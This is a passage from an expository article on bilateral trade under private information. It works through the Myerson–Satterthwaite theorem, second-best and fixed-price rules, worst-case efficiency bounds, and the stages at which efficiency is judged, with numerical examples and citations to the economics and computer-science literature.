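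Two self-interested traders can therefore fall far below the second best even when neither has made a mistake or wishes the other harm. The cause may be what they expect of each other. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, which reports eight experiments, suggests that people often avoid the worst of these outcomes. The subjects captured a large portion of the gains from trade, and their offers were broadly similar to those in the linear equilibrium.

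Under other distributions, the auction's equilibria may be inefficient even by standards that account for private information. Gresik (1996), in *Incentive-efficient equilibria of two-party sealed-bid bargaining games*, derives the conditions under which an equilibrium with strictly increasing offers meets such a standard.

### Fixed prices

Traders do not have to coordinate their expectations if someone sets the price in advance and each trader only accepts or refuses. At a fixed price of $50, they trade when the seller's valuation is below $50 and the buyer's is above it. This happens in a quarter of all meetings and creates an average gain of $50, so the expected gain per meeting is $12.50, or 75% of the first best.

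Completed sales are worth $50 on average under both the fixed price and the second-best rule, but the second-best rule produces more of them. The fixed price allows a sale between a $45 seller and a $55 buyer, which is worth only $10, but prevents one between a $55 seller and a $95 buyer, which is worth $40.

The procedures compare as follows in the uniform example:

| Procedure | Meetings that end in a sale | Expected gains per meeting | Share of first best |
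|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade (not attainable) | 50% | $16.67 | 100% |
| Sealed offers, linear equilibrium (second best) | 28.1% | $14.06 | 84.4% |
| Fixed price of $50 | 25% | $12.50 | 75% |
| One trader names a final price | 25% | $12.50 | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | 12.5% | $8.33 | 50% |
| Fixed price of $10 | 9% | $4.50 | 27% |

A fixed price makes it easy for traders to see what to do. A seller should accept any price above her valuation, whatever she believes about the buyer. According to *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), Hagerty and Rogerson proved that fixed prices and lotteries over them are the only voluntary, budget-balanced rules that make honesty best whatever the other trader does. In the uniform example, requiring honesty to be best in this stricter sense therefore lowers the attainable share of the gains from trade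 from 84.4% to 75%.

For other distributions, McAfee shows that the fraction of the first best that a fixed price secures is at least the share of sellers who would accept the price or the share of buyers who would, whichever is smaller. If the median buyer values the object more than the median seller does, at least half of each group would accept any price between the two medians, so such a price secures at least half of the first best.

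McAfee also considers the case where both valuations follow exponential distributions. When the two means are equal, the best fixed price yields about 74% of the first best. This share falls as sellers' valuations rise relative to buyers', but the possible gains from trade also shrink.

### The worst case over all distributions

The uniform example might be unusually favorable, so computer scientists have asked how small a share of the first best the second best can be, across all pairs of independent distributions.

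Blumrosen and Mizrahi found distributions for which the share is at most 2/*e*, or 73.6%. For a long time, nobody could rule out that it could be close to zero. Then Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) that traders can always secure at least 10%, and improved this to 1/8.23, or 12.2%, in an appendix. In their procedure, a coin toss decides which trader names a take-it-or-leave-it price. Fei raised the guarantee for the same procedure to 31.8% in 2022, and Hartline and Wang's *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025) reaches this figure with a geometric proof.

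The second best is at least as good as any particular procedure, so these guarantees apply to it too. The worst case therefore had to lie between 31.8% and 73.6%. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that it is exactly one half. Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, reached the same bound by a different method and extended it to markets with many buyers and sellers. Both papers are recent preprints, but each constructs its own set of cases in which the share approaches one half, which makes an error in the figure less likely.

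Both proofs start from the price λ on the budget. For any λ, consider the largest possible value of expected gains plus λ times the budget balance. The second best equals the smallest of these values over all λ. To show that it is at least half of the first best, one therefore has to find, for every λ, a rule that brings the sum to at least that level. Bei and colleagues construct rules that guarantee the following share of the first best, where B is Euler's beta function:

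(1 + λ)/B(1/(1 + λ), 1/(1 + λ))

This share is 100% when λ is 0 and about 64% when λ is 1. It approaches one half as λ grows without limit.

The distributions that come close to one half are extreme. In those that Liu and colleagues construct, almost all sellers value the object at nearly $100 and almost all buyers at nearly $0. A very small share of sellers value it at exactly $0, and an equally small share of buyers at exactly $100. The second-best rule allows only sales that involve one of these rare traders. The result also depends heavily on the exact shape of the distributions. For a closely related family, which the paper includes for comparison, the figure approaches 100%.

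The guarantee is higher under more ordinary conditions. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, consider buyers with a monotone hazard rate: as the price rises, each further small increase drives away at least as large a share of the remaining buyers as the one before. The uniform distribution has this property. For such buyers, the second best is at least 72.5% of the first best, whatever the distribution of the seller's valuation. If each trader has only two possible valuations, as in Myerson's example, the worst case is 8/9 of the first best, or 88.9%.

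Simple procedures can do worse than the second best. Fei's *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade* (2022) notes that, in general, neither a fixed price nor a procedure in which the same side always names the price guarantees any positive share of the first best. The coin toss does guarantee one, and Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026) raised the proven share to 1/*e*, or 36.8%, in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*. In *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Shang and Chen (2026) constructed cases in which the coin toss yields only about 43.7%. Its exact worst case is still unknown, but it is below the one half that the best rule guarantees.

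Bei, Li and their colleagues calculate that an outside subsidy worth 1% of the first best raises the guaranteed share from 50% to at least 56.6%, and a 10% subsidy raises it to around 73.5%. Guaranteeing full efficiency for all distributions would require a subsidy as large as the first best, and the uniform example requires the same. In that example, λ is 1/2 at the second best, so the first dollar of subsidy adds about 50 cents to the expected gains from trade.

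## Efficiency judged before, during and after the parties learn their valuations

The second best yields the largest achievable expected gains, but not every trader would choose it. In Myerson's example with two possible valuations per trader, the second-best rule secures expected gains of $33.33 out of a possible $35. Under this rule, a seller who values her object at $80 receives exactly $80 for it, so she gains nothing by taking part. She would prefer a rule with fewer sales at better prices. Before she learned her valuation, however, she would have preferred the rule with the larger expected gains.

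Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which the parties' welfare is measured and in whether incentive constraints are considered. Čopič (2017), in *Robust Efficient Decision Rules*, credits Wilson with an earlier definition that left incentives out.

### Three stages and two sets of rules

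One rule dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. What "everyone" means depends on the stage. For a rule *d*′ to dominate a rule *d*, the following must hold, with at least one strict inequality:

- Ex ante, before anyone knows their type: *U*ᵢ(*d*′) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*d*) for each party *i*, where *U*ᵢ is the party's expected payoff over all types.
- Interim, when each party knows only its own type *t*ᵢ: *U*ᵢ(*d*′ | *t*ᵢ) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*d* | *t*ᵢ) for each possible type of each party.
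- Ex post, when everyone knows the full combination of types *t*: *u*ᵢ(*d*′, *t*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*d*, *t*) for each party in each combination.

With two traders who each have two possible valuations, there are two comparisons to make ex ante, four interim and eight ex post.

A rule is efficient at a given stage if no feasible rule dominates it at that stage. The classical concepts count every rule as feasible, including rules under which people would lie. The incentive-constrained concepts count only incentive-compatible rules, and in the trading examples participation must also be voluntary and the rules must work without outside money.

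| Stage | Whose welfare counts | Any rule feasible | Only incentive-compatible rules feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Each party, before it knows its type | Ex ante efficient | Ex ante incentive-efficient |
| Interim | Each type of each party | Interim efficient | Interim incentive-efficient |
| Ex post | Each party in each combination of types | Ex post efficient | Ex post incentive-efficient |

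A party's interim payoff is the average of its ex post payoffs over the other party's types. Its ex ante payoff is the average of its interim payoffs over its own types. If every type has a positive probability, averaging cannot reverse an inequality or turn a strict one into an equality. So a rule that dominates another ex post also dominates it interim, and one that dominates it interim also dominates it ex ante.

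A rule is efficient when no feasible rule dominates it, so the implications run the other way for efficiency. Every ex ante efficient rule is interim efficient, and every interim efficient rule is ex post efficient. The proof does not depend on which rules are feasible, so the same is true among incentive-compatible rules.

One can also find efficient rules by maximizing a weighted sum of the parties' payoffs. Ex ante, each party has a single weight. At the interim stage, a party's weight may depend on its own type, so an $80 seller may get more weight than a $0 seller. Ex post, the weight may depend on everyone's types.

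### When the classical standards differ

The three classical standards can differ when people dislike risk. Suppose two people divide 10 units of a good, and each person's utility is the square root of what they receive. Each has one of two equally likely types. If their types match, the first person gets everything, and otherwise the second does. This rule is ex post efficient, because in each case one person can gain only at the other's expense. But someone who knows only their own type faces an even gamble between 10 units and none, with an expected utility of 1.58. Five units for certain would give each person 2.24, so the rule is not interim efficient.

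*Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies* (Hahn and Yannelis, 1997) describes an economy in which the interim and ex ante standards also differ. Two people with the same square-root utility are equally likely to be in any of three situations: both have 10 units, only the first has 10, or only the second has 10. Each learns only their own holding. Suppose they agree that anyone with 10 units will give 2 to a partner who has none. Before they learn their holdings, this agreement raises each person's expected utility from 2.11 to 2.47. But someone who knows they have 10 units would refuse, because their expected utility would fall from 3.16 to 3.00.

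No other sharing rule would persuade them either. A person with 10 units who gives some to a partner with none needs compensation when both have 10. The other person would have to provide it, and could recover it only from a partner who has nothing. So not sharing is interim efficient but not ex ante efficient.

Hahn and Yannelis use this economy to show why some sharing contracts may not be viable. When both people have 10 units, one of them can claim to have none, and the other cannot detect the lie. They also caution that no single definition of efficiency suits every environment.

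For risk-neutral traders who can pay each other any amount, the three classical standards coincide. In Myerson's example, every rule that transfers the object exactly when the buyer values it more produces an average total gain of $35 per meeting. An alternative to any of these rules can only divide the $35 differently or produce less, so it cannot make both traders better off at any stage. For such traders, the choice of stage matters only because of the incentive constraints.

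### Strong and weak traders

Myerson calls a trader weak if they would accept a wider range of prices. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are weak, while the $80 seller and the $20 buyer are strong. Trade benefits both parties unless both are strong.

He then considers rules that treat the two sides alike. Two weak traders always trade at $50, and two strong traders never trade. A weak and a strong trader trade with probability *q*. If they trade, the weak trader's profit is *y* and the strong trader's is 20 − *y*. For example, if *y* is $10, a $0 seller sells to a $20 buyer at $10.

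Strong traders take part only if *y* is at most $20. Weak traders must also have no reason to claim to be strong. If a weak trader is honest and meets an honest partner, their expected profit is:

½*qy* + ½ × 50

If they claim to be strong, they lose nothing against a strong partner, with whom they would then not trade, except the *y* they might have earned. Against a weak partner they trade with probability *q* at a much better price, so their expected profit is:

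½*q*(100 − *y*)

Honesty is at least as good when *q* ≤ 25/(50 − *y*). The more profit a rule leaves to strong traders, the more attractive it is to imitate them, and the more of their sales the mediator has to cancel. Setting *q* as high as the constraint permits gives the following results for three values of *y*:

| Weak trader's profit from a strong partner (*y*) | Chance of such a sale (*q*) | Strong trader's expected profit | Weak trader's expected profit | Expected gains per meeting | Meetings that miss a beneficial trade |
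|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5/6 | $0 | $33.33 | $33.33 | 1 in 12 |
| $10 | 5/8 | $3.13 | $28.13 | $31.25 | 3 in 16 |
| $0 | 1/2 | $5 | $25 | $30 | 1 in 4 |

With *y* at $20, the result is the second-best rule. With *y* at $0, a weak seller gives the object to a strong buyer for free half the time, and they fail to trade the other half. Myerson assumes that traders accept a recommended sale only if it makes neither of them worse off, so *y* cannot be below $0.

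Ex ante, each trader is equally likely to be strong or weak and expects $16.67 from the rule with *y* at $20, compared with $15 from the rule with *y* at $0. Both traders would therefore choose the first rule, which is ex ante incentive-efficient because no incentive-compatible rule gives both of them more.

At the interim stage, neither rule dominates the other, because a strong trader gains $5 from switching to the rule with *y* at $0, while a weak trader loses $8.33. Myerson states that all three rules are interim incentive-efficient, even among rules that can treat buyers and sellers differently.

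The three rules lie on a straight line. If *S* is a strong trader's expected profit and *W* is a weak trader's, then:

5*S* + 3*W* = 100

Each extra dollar for strong traders costs weak traders about $1.67. Someone will therefore prefer *y* = $0 to *y* = $20 only if they count a strong trader's dollar as worth more than 1.67 times a weak trader's. Ex ante, the two types are equally likely and their dollars count equally, so *y* = $20 is better. Myerson notes that his 1984 generalization of Nash's bargaining solution selects *y* = $0.

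The ex ante standard suits parties who choose a rule before they learn their valuations, but two strangers bargaining over a used car already know theirs. The strong seller would have preferred the second-best rule before she learned her valuation, but that gives her no reason to accept the rule now.

### Why one judges a rule and not an outcome

When the mediator cancels a sale between a $0 seller and a $20 buyer under the second-best rule, the outcome is inefficient, but such cancellations give $100 buyers a reason to report their valuations truthfully. The way the rule treats one pair of traders therefore affects how traders with other valuations behave.

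This is why incentive efficiency, as Myerson defines it, applies to the mechanism and not just to a particular allocation. It would make no sense to call the second-best rule efficient in the five out of six cases where this pair trades and inefficient in the sixth, because the traders would have had to accept the whole rule before either knew which case would occur.

Myerson points out that the second-best rule works only if the traders report to the mediator separately. Suppose a $0 seller learns that the buyer has already reported $100. She would earn $50 by being honest, but if she reported $80, she would sell for $80 five times in six and earn $66.67 on average. She would therefore lie, although under the same prices and probabilities she would be honest if the reports were confidential. *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem* (1987) deals with this kind of problem,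 in which players learn from each other's public messages.

### The ex post standard with incentive constraints

Economists usually set aside the sixth concept, ex post incentive efficiency. Čopič reports that Holmstrom and Myerson regarded the ex post stage as one where all information is public. Nobody then has anything to conceal, so incentive constraints no longer matter and the classical standard applies. By that standard, a missed sale is inefficient if the seller values the good at $0 and the buyer values it at $20.

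Čopič disagrees, because a rule that is not incentive compatible cannot describe the equilibrium outcome of any institution and so is not a real alternative to a rule that is. He therefore requires the constraints to hold ex post, meaning that in every combination of types, honesty is best for each party and nobody loses. He calls a rule robust efficient if no other rule that meets these constraints dominates it ex post.

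He also proves that one rule dominates another ex post exactly when it does so ex ante under every common prior that gives each combination of types a positive probability. If the first rule were worse for someone in even one combination, it would also be worse for that person ex ante under a prior that made this combination very likely. His standard therefore suits a designer who does not know how likely the different valuations are.

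The disadvantage of the ex post standard is that it leaves many rules unranked. In the uniform example, a fixed price of $50 yields an average gain of $12.50 per meeting, and a fixed price of $10 yields only $4.50. But a seller who values the good at $5 and a buyer who values it at $30 would trade at $10 and not at $50, so the higher price does not dominate the lower one ex post. If the traders know the distribution of valuations, the interim and ex ante standards take that knowledge into account.

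### When everyone would vote for another rule

Whether the parties could all agree to replace an interim incentive-efficient rule depends on what they know about each other.

A set of types is common knowledge if every party whose type is in the set is certain that the others' types are in it too. According to Čopič, Holmstrom and Myerson showed that a rule is interim incentive-efficient exactly when there is no such set in which everyone prefers another feasible rule.

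To see why, suppose there were such a set. The parties could use the better rule whenever their types fell in the set and keep the old rule otherwise. A party in the set who reported a type outside it would bring back the old rule. That lie would not help, because lying was no better than honesty under the old rule, and honesty now leaves the party at least as well off as before. A party outside the set would be certain that the others were outside it too, so nothing would change for them. The combined rule would be incentive compatible and would dominate the old one, so the old one could not have been efficient.

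In Myerson's example, neither trader can rule out either of the other's two possible valuations. The only set of types that is common knowledge is the set of all types, so the traders can be sure that they both prefer a new rule only if every type prefers it.

However, two people may both prefer a new rule without either knowing that the other does. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which the parties may unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. They call a rule durable if it can resist such rejection. Evans and Reiche (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, explain the test as a vote on an alternative proposed by a neutral third party. A rule is durable if the parties would not vote unanimously to replace it, whatever their types and the alternative proposed.

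A choice among three options shows how an efficient rule can fail this test. Two business partners must decide whether to repair, extend or relocate their shop, and they cannot pay each other. Each partner has two equally likely types, independent of the other's, with these payoffs:

| Partner | Repair | Extend | Relocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner, if she prefers repairing | 3 | 2 | 0 |
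| First partner, if she prefers relocating | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Second partner, if he prefers repairing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second partner, if he prefers extending | 0 | 4 | −6 |

Under their current rule, they extend the shop if the second partner says he prefers extending. Otherwise they do whatever the first partner says she prefers. If both are honest, the rule produces the highest total payoff in all four cases, so no other rule could make both of them better off ex ante. Honesty is also in their interest. For example, if the second partner prefers repairing, his expected payoff from saying so is 1.5, because the first partner is equally likely to choose repairing or relocating. If he claimed to prefer extending, he would get 1.

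Now someone proposes repairing the shop whatever the partners report. If both partners prefer repairing, they vote unanimously to replace the current rule, even though it is incentive-efficient. The first partner would get a certain 3 instead of the 2.5 she expects under the current rule, and the second would get 3 instead of 1.5.

In this case, the current rule would have led them to repair the shop anyway, so the new rule changes nothing. The harm occurs when the first partner votes against the proposal and it fails, because the second partner then learns that she prefers relocating. If he prefers repairing, he now knows that an honest report would lead to relocation, which is worth nothing to him, so he claims to prefer extending and gets 1. The first partner gets 4 instead of the 8 she would have got under the current rule, and the expected total payoff falls from 7 to 6.25.

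But Holmstrom and Myerson prove that efficient durable rules exist. Traders using the second-best rule in Myerson's example might vote on whether to replace it with a guaranteed sale at $82. An $80 seller and a $100 buyer would both accept if they knew each other's valuations, because she would gain $2 instead of nothing and he would gain $18 instead of an average of $16.67. But a $0 seller would also vote for the proposal, so the seller's vote doesn't reveal her valuation. Not knowing which seller he faces, the $100 buyer expects $33.33 from the existing rule and votes against the proposal. A $20 buyer would also vote against it, so the buyer's vote doesn't reveal his valuation either, and the existing rule still works.

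Crawford's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (1985) reformulates the problem in terms of when the parties commit themselves. Some argue that parties who agree on a rule before they learn their private information can reach an incentive-efficient result. If they already have that information, bargaining over the rule may reveal some of it, which can further limit what they can achieve by contract. Crawford characterizes these limits and compares them with Holmstrom and Myerson's.

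He also shows that at least one procedure for choosing a rule avoids the extra loss. Under it, parties who already know their types can reach the same incentive-efficient results as parties who committed themselves earlier. So when parties have private information, whether they lose anything by choosing a rule late depends on the procedure they use to choose it.

Parties may also want to change the outcome after a rule has produced it. Under the second-best rule, a $0 seller who fails to sell can infer that the buyer's valuation is $20, because a sale to a $100 buyer would have been certain. Both would then prefer a sale at $10. The rule therefore fails the test in the literature on renegotiation after the outcome, which requires that the parties never unanimously prefer a different outcome.

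Evans and Reiche study a less demanding form of renegotiation, in which one of the two parties proposes the change. In their model, the parties choose a quantity and a payment, and only one party, the agent, has private information. After the agent reports under the original rule, the other party may offer a new one. For a large class of rules, the agent still ends up with the same quantity and payment as they would without renegotiation. The agent randomizes among reports that understate their type, so the other party learns too little to profit from a new offer and proposes the original rule again, from which the agent then chooses that quantity and payment.

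Being able to renegotiate does not necessarily remove the inefficiency, at least when only one side has private information. All types of agent except the highest may still end up with less than the efficient quantity.

### Whether incentive efficiency only renames failure

A skeptic might object that calling a rule "incentive-efficient" only makes its failure sound better, since the seller with a valuation of $0 and the buyer with a valuation of $20 still lose a gain of $20.

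The term does make a claim about the alternatives, though, and this claim can be false. Consider the equilibrium of the split-the-difference plan in which the seller always claims $80 and sells only to a $100 buyer, at $90. A mediator could offer the following rule instead:

| Seller's report | Buyer's report | Chance of a sale | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $100 | certain | $91.25 |
| $0 | $100 | certain | $87.50 |
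| $0 | $20 | 1 in 4 | $15 |
| $80 | $20 | none | no trade |

Under the new rule, both types of seller and both types of buyer expect 62.5 cents more than in the equilibrium, and honesty is still optimal for each of them. For example, a $100 buyer expects $10.63 whether he reports his valuation truthfully or claims $20. The equilibrium is therefore not interim incentive-efficient. The traders could all vote for the new rule without revealing anything about themselves, because every type prefers it.

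The $0 seller and the $20 buyer can thus miss the same deal under the second-best rule or in the $90 equilibrium. Only in the $90 equilibrium were they together using a worse procedure than they had to, because another feasible rule would have been better for every type.

The skeptic is right that many rules pass the test. Suppose the seller always demands $100 and a $100 buyer always accepts. The buyer never gains anything, and expected gains are $30, the same as in the $90 equilibrium, yet this rule is interim incentive-efficient. Raising the chance of a sale between a $0 seller and a $20 buyer by one percentage point would create an average of 5 cents per meeting. But to keep $100 buyers from claiming $20, the rule would have to give them an extra 20 cents per meeting on average, and the seller would have to pay the difference. At a price of $90, $100 buyers already gain enough from honesty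 that the rule could allow some sales to $20 buyers without tempting them to lie.

A rule is incentive efficient if nobody could propose another feasible rule that everyone knew to be at least as good for every type and better for some. Such a rule may therefore be unfair or produce less than the largest possible gains.

Which rules are feasible also depends on how the traders behave. If they split the difference honestly even when lying paid more, strong traders would expect $5 and weak traders $30. That is the same for strong traders as under the rule with *y* at $0, and $5 more for weak traders. The rule with *y* at $0 is incentive-efficient only because self-interested weak traders would lie instead of splitting the difference honestly.

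## When full efficiency is attainable after all

Private information excuses a lost deal only where the assumptions of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem hold. If one fails, self-interested traders may have had a procedure that would have completed every worthwhile trade, and an observer can ask why they did not use it.

One test covers many of these cases. The broker described earlier keeps both traders honest by giving each the entire gain from the trade, so he loses an amount equal to that gain. He can try to recover the loss by charging each side a fixed entry fee, set so that the trader least eager to take part just breaks even. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, credit Krishna and Perry, and Makowski and Mezzetti, with showing that a voluntary, efficient rule without outside money exists exactly when these fees cover the loss on average.

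In the uniform example, a buyer at $0 and a seller at $100 expect to gain nothing from the broker's scheme. Both fees are therefore zero, and the loss of $16.67 per meeting remains.

### Committing before anyone knows a valuation

Suppose the traders sign up before either learns what the object is worth to them. Each then expects to gain $16.67 from the broker's scheme. The broker can cover his loss by charging each trader $8.33, which leaves each with an expected gain of $8.33. Under the second-best rule, each would expect only $7.03.

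The d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet rule gives the traders the same $8.33 without a broker. *Paying the Expected Externality for a Price Quote Achieves Bargaining Efficiency* (Chatterjee, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1978) applies the same idea to a procedure closer to ordinary bargaining. The seller names a final price *z*, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Either way, the buyer pays the seller a bonus equal to a buyer's expected gain from being offered that price. In the uniform example, the bonus is (1 − *z*)²/2.

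Without the bonus, a seller who values the object at $40 would ask $70 and expect a profit of $9. The bonus for asking $70 is $4.50, which would raise her expected gain to $13.50. If she asks $40, she makes nothing on the sale but receives a bonus of $18. She therefore asks for her valuation, and the buyer accepts whenever he values the object more than she does. A fixed payment of $8.33 from the seller to the buyer divides the expected gains equally.

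In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the seller's valuation is uniform between 0 and 2 and the buyer's between 1 and 3. The bonus raises the share of meetings that end in a sale from 1/2 to 7/8 and increases the expected gains from 13/16 to 25/24.

The agreement must bind the traders after they learn their valuations, since some of them will then expect to lose and would withdraw if they could. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a historical example of how a right to refuse can delay improvements. English villages enclosed open fields and drained marshland much earlier than French villages did, arguably because French villages required unanimous consent.

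So whether private information excuses a failure depends partly on when the parties could first have made a contract. Two firms that sign a ten-year supply agreement, for example, can settle the rules before they know what each delivery will be worth.

An outsider could also pay the subsidy of $16.67 per meeting, but would not get the money back. The theorem's condition applies to averages, so an insurer who needs to break even cannot help by covering the deficit in some meetings and recovering it in others. Few bargainers have someone willing to pay the subsidy, and their failure to reach an efficient outcome is not evidence of whether they would accept it.

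### Gaps between the possible valuations

The theorem assumes that each trader's possible valuations form an interval without gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller values the object at $1 or $4 and the buyer values it at $0 or $3, with equal probabilities. Only the $1 seller and the $3 buyer should trade. A fixed price of $2 allows exactly this trade, so the outcome is fully efficient.

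Even with only a few possible valuations, full efficiency may be unattainable. In Myerson's example, where sellers value the good at $0 or $80 and buyers at $20 or $100, even the second-best rule loses some of the gains from trade. No single price suits every pair that should trade, and $0 sellers and $100 buyers are common enough to make lying attractive. If these two groups each made up 40% of their side instead of half, the traders could complete every worthwhile sale at prices of $20, $50 and $80. A $100 buyer would then expect a gain of $32 whether he was honest or claimed to value the good at $20.

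Myerson and Satterthwaite note that full efficiency becomes impossible again if valuations throughout the two ranges have even a small positive density. But the unavoidable loss may be tiny. Suppose one trader in 100 on each side has a valuation drawn from the whole range, and the rest are as in the $2 example. At least 98% of meetings involve only the original valuations, and the price of $2 still works in all of them. The theorem therefore can't explain why such traders would often fail to make worthwhile deals.

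The traders can also reach full efficiency if their ranges do not overlap. If sellers' valuations lie between $0 and $40 and buyers' between $60 and $100, everyone would accept a price of $50. Deals may still fail if the traders bargain in a way that doesn't fix the price at $50. When buyers' valuations are uniform over their range, a $40 seller who can name a final price does better to ask $70 than $60. Her expected profit rises from $20 to $22.50, but the quarter of buyers who value the object at less than $70 would refuse.

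Both traders knew in advance that a sale was worthwhile and that a price of $50 would secure it. Private information made the seller's demand risky, but the deal failed because she tried to get a larger share.

### Related valuations

One trader's valuation may be a clue to the other's, for example because both care about the condition of the object. The broker can then base a trader's entry fee on what the other reports.

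Suppose that in Myerson's example a $100 buyer meets an $80 seller 55% of the time and a $0 seller 45% of the time, while for a $20 buyer these figures are reversed. If the traders complete every worthwhile sale at $20, $50 or $80, a $100 buyer can gain an extra $2.50 on average by claiming $20. To prevent this, the broker requires every buyer who reports $20 to accept a bet that pays the buyer $11.25 if the seller reports $0 and costs the buyer $13.75 if she reports $80.

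The bet is fair for a real $20 buyer. A $100 buyer who takes it loses $2.50 on average, because he is more likely than a $20 buyer to face an $80 seller. He therefore no longer gains by lying. Sellers who report $80 accept a matching bet on the buyer's report. Every worthwhile trade then takes place, every trader is willing to join, and the broker breaks even on average.

The weaker the relation between the valuations, the larger the bet must be:

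| Chance that a $100 buyer meets an $80 seller | Buyer who reports $20 receives, if the seller reports $0 | Buyer who reports $20 pays, if the seller reports $80 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $11.25 | $13.75 |
| 51% | $110.25 | $114.75 |
| 50.1% | about $1,235 | about $1,240 |

As the chance approaches 50%, the stakes grow without limit, although the object is never worth more than $100 to anyone.

McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extend this approach to continuous valuations. They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for making information rents arbitrarily small, and conclude that large rents are an artifact of assuming independence. They also show that two-person bargaining has an efficient solution if the distribution of valuations meets two further conditions. According to McAfee, the buyer's payment in that solution depends on the seller's information.

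The bets work only if the traders can afford to lose them, do not mind the risk, and agree on the exact probabilities. If the true chance were 50% instead of 51%, the second bet in the table would lose a $20 buyer $2.25 on average, so the buyer would stay out. Correlation also does not help under every distribution. *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2024) proves that no deterministic, incentive-compatible mechanism of the kind it studies can guarantee more than about 74% of the greatest possible welfare.

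Few people would bet $1,240 on a stranger's valuation of a $20 object, so traders' failure to exploit a weak correlation is not evidence of ill will.

### Shared ownership

The theorem assumes that one party owns the whole object. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer's *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) considers partners who each own a share and want to give the whole object to whichever partner values it most.

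Suppose two partners each own half of a partnership, and their valuations of the whole are independent and uniform between $0 and $100. A partner certain to sell would want to overstate her valuation, and one certain to buy would want to understate it. But neither knows whether she will buy or sell, so these incentives partly cancel out.

The following rule is efficient, with valuations again written as fractions of $100. The partner with the higher report *h* gets the object and pays the other (*h*² − *l*²)/2, where *l* is the lower report. If the reports are $70 and $40, the payment is $16.50. Honesty is each partner's best choice for the same reason as under the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet rule.

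A partner who values the object at $50 has the least to gain. She is equally likely to buy or sell, so she gets the object half the time, which is worth $25 on average, and she receives $4.17 more than she pays. Her half share was also worth $25, so she gains $4.17 by taking part, and a partner with any other valuation gains more. In this example, with suitable payments, both partners will willingly trade efficiently whenever the smaller share is at least about 21%.

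Business partners with similar stakes therefore have less excuse than a buyer and a seller for failing to leave the firm with whoever values it most. Their failure need not show ill will, since they may not know of a suitable rule, but private information did not make it inevitable.

### Divisible goods

McAfee showed in 1991 that efficient trade may also be possible when the traders choose how much to trade, as when a union supplies labor. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015), this result requires large expected gains and an uninformed third party who can absorb imbalances in the payments.

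For example, a farmer can produce grain at a constant cost per ton, drawn uniformly between $0 and $100. A mill values the first ton at an amount drawn uniformly between $200 and $300, and the value of further grain falls steadily by $1 per ton. If the farmer's cost is $50 and the mill's first ton is worth $250, they should trade 200 tons, for a gain of $20,000.

The average gain is $20,833, so the broker loses that much on average if he gives each side the entire gain. But even the highest-cost farmer and the lowest-value mill expect to gain $11,667 each. The broker can charge each side that much and collect $23,333, which more than covers his average loss.

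If the first ton were worth only $150 to $250, the fees would bring in $10,833, which is less than the average loss of $12,083. Full efficiency would be impossible, even though the two could always gain from trading at least 50 tons. So with a divisible good, even when both sides know that some trade is worthwhile, full efficiency requires the certain part of the gain to be large enough to pay for the information that determines the exact quantity.

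### Two assets

Figueroa and Skreta study two parties who bargain over two assets. Each party privately knows three valuations, one for each asset alone and one for the pair, and the two parties' valuations are independent. The assets are complements if the pair is always worth more than the sum of its parts, and substitutes if it is always worth less. Ownership is concentrated if one party starts with both assets, and dispersed if each starts with one.

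They also consider identical assets, where a party's only private information is the value of a single unit, and a second unit adds a fixed multiple of that value. The multiple is above one for complements and below one for substitutes. Full efficiency is possible in these cases:

| Assets | One party owns both | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Different, complements | Never | Under some distributions |
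| Different, substitutes | Under some distributions | Never |
| Identical, complements | Never | Always if the parties' valuations have the same distribution, otherwise under some distributions |
| Identical, substitutes | Never | Under some distributions |

For identical assets with one owner, the result assumes uncertainty about whether trade is worthwhile. "Under some distributions" means that efficient rules exist for some distributions of valuations but not all.

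If one party owns two complements, splitting them is never efficient. The parties are in effect bargaining over a single object, so the original problem returns.

When two parties own different but complementary assets, the gain from combining them can be large enough to pay the information rents. In Figueroa and Skreta's example, scaled to dollars, each party values its own asset at up to $100 and the pair at up to $300. Full efficiency is possible if both parties nearly always value the pair at clearly more than $200. Whichever party acquires the pair can then pay the other the most its asset could have been worth to it, $100.

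If the assets are substitutes but not identical, and each party owns one, each may claim to value its own asset highly and the other's not at all. Whatever the distributions of their valuations, the gains from trade are too small to pay both parties enough to be honest.

The result for a single owner of two different substitutes depends on the unusual assumption that an owner cannot freely discard an asset. In the example, the owner typically values the first asset alone at about $1, the second alone at about $90, and the pair at only about $1, as if holding both created a costly obligation. The other party values the two assets at about $20 and $50. The owner gains enough from giving up the first asset to cover the information rents. Figueroa and Skreta mention patents with maintenance fees and assets bundled with debt as possible cases, and state that the result would disappear if owners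 could discard assets at no cost.

An observer of a failed merger or patent deal therefore needs to know who owned what and how the assets fit together. Even in the favorable cases, the observer can conclude that the parties could have avoided all inefficiency only if the distributions also permit it.

### Objects that are valuable relative to wealth

The theorem assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not they have the object, and however much money they have. This is reasonable for a used book but less so for a house. Garratt and Pycia assume instead that traders will pay more for the object when they are richer.

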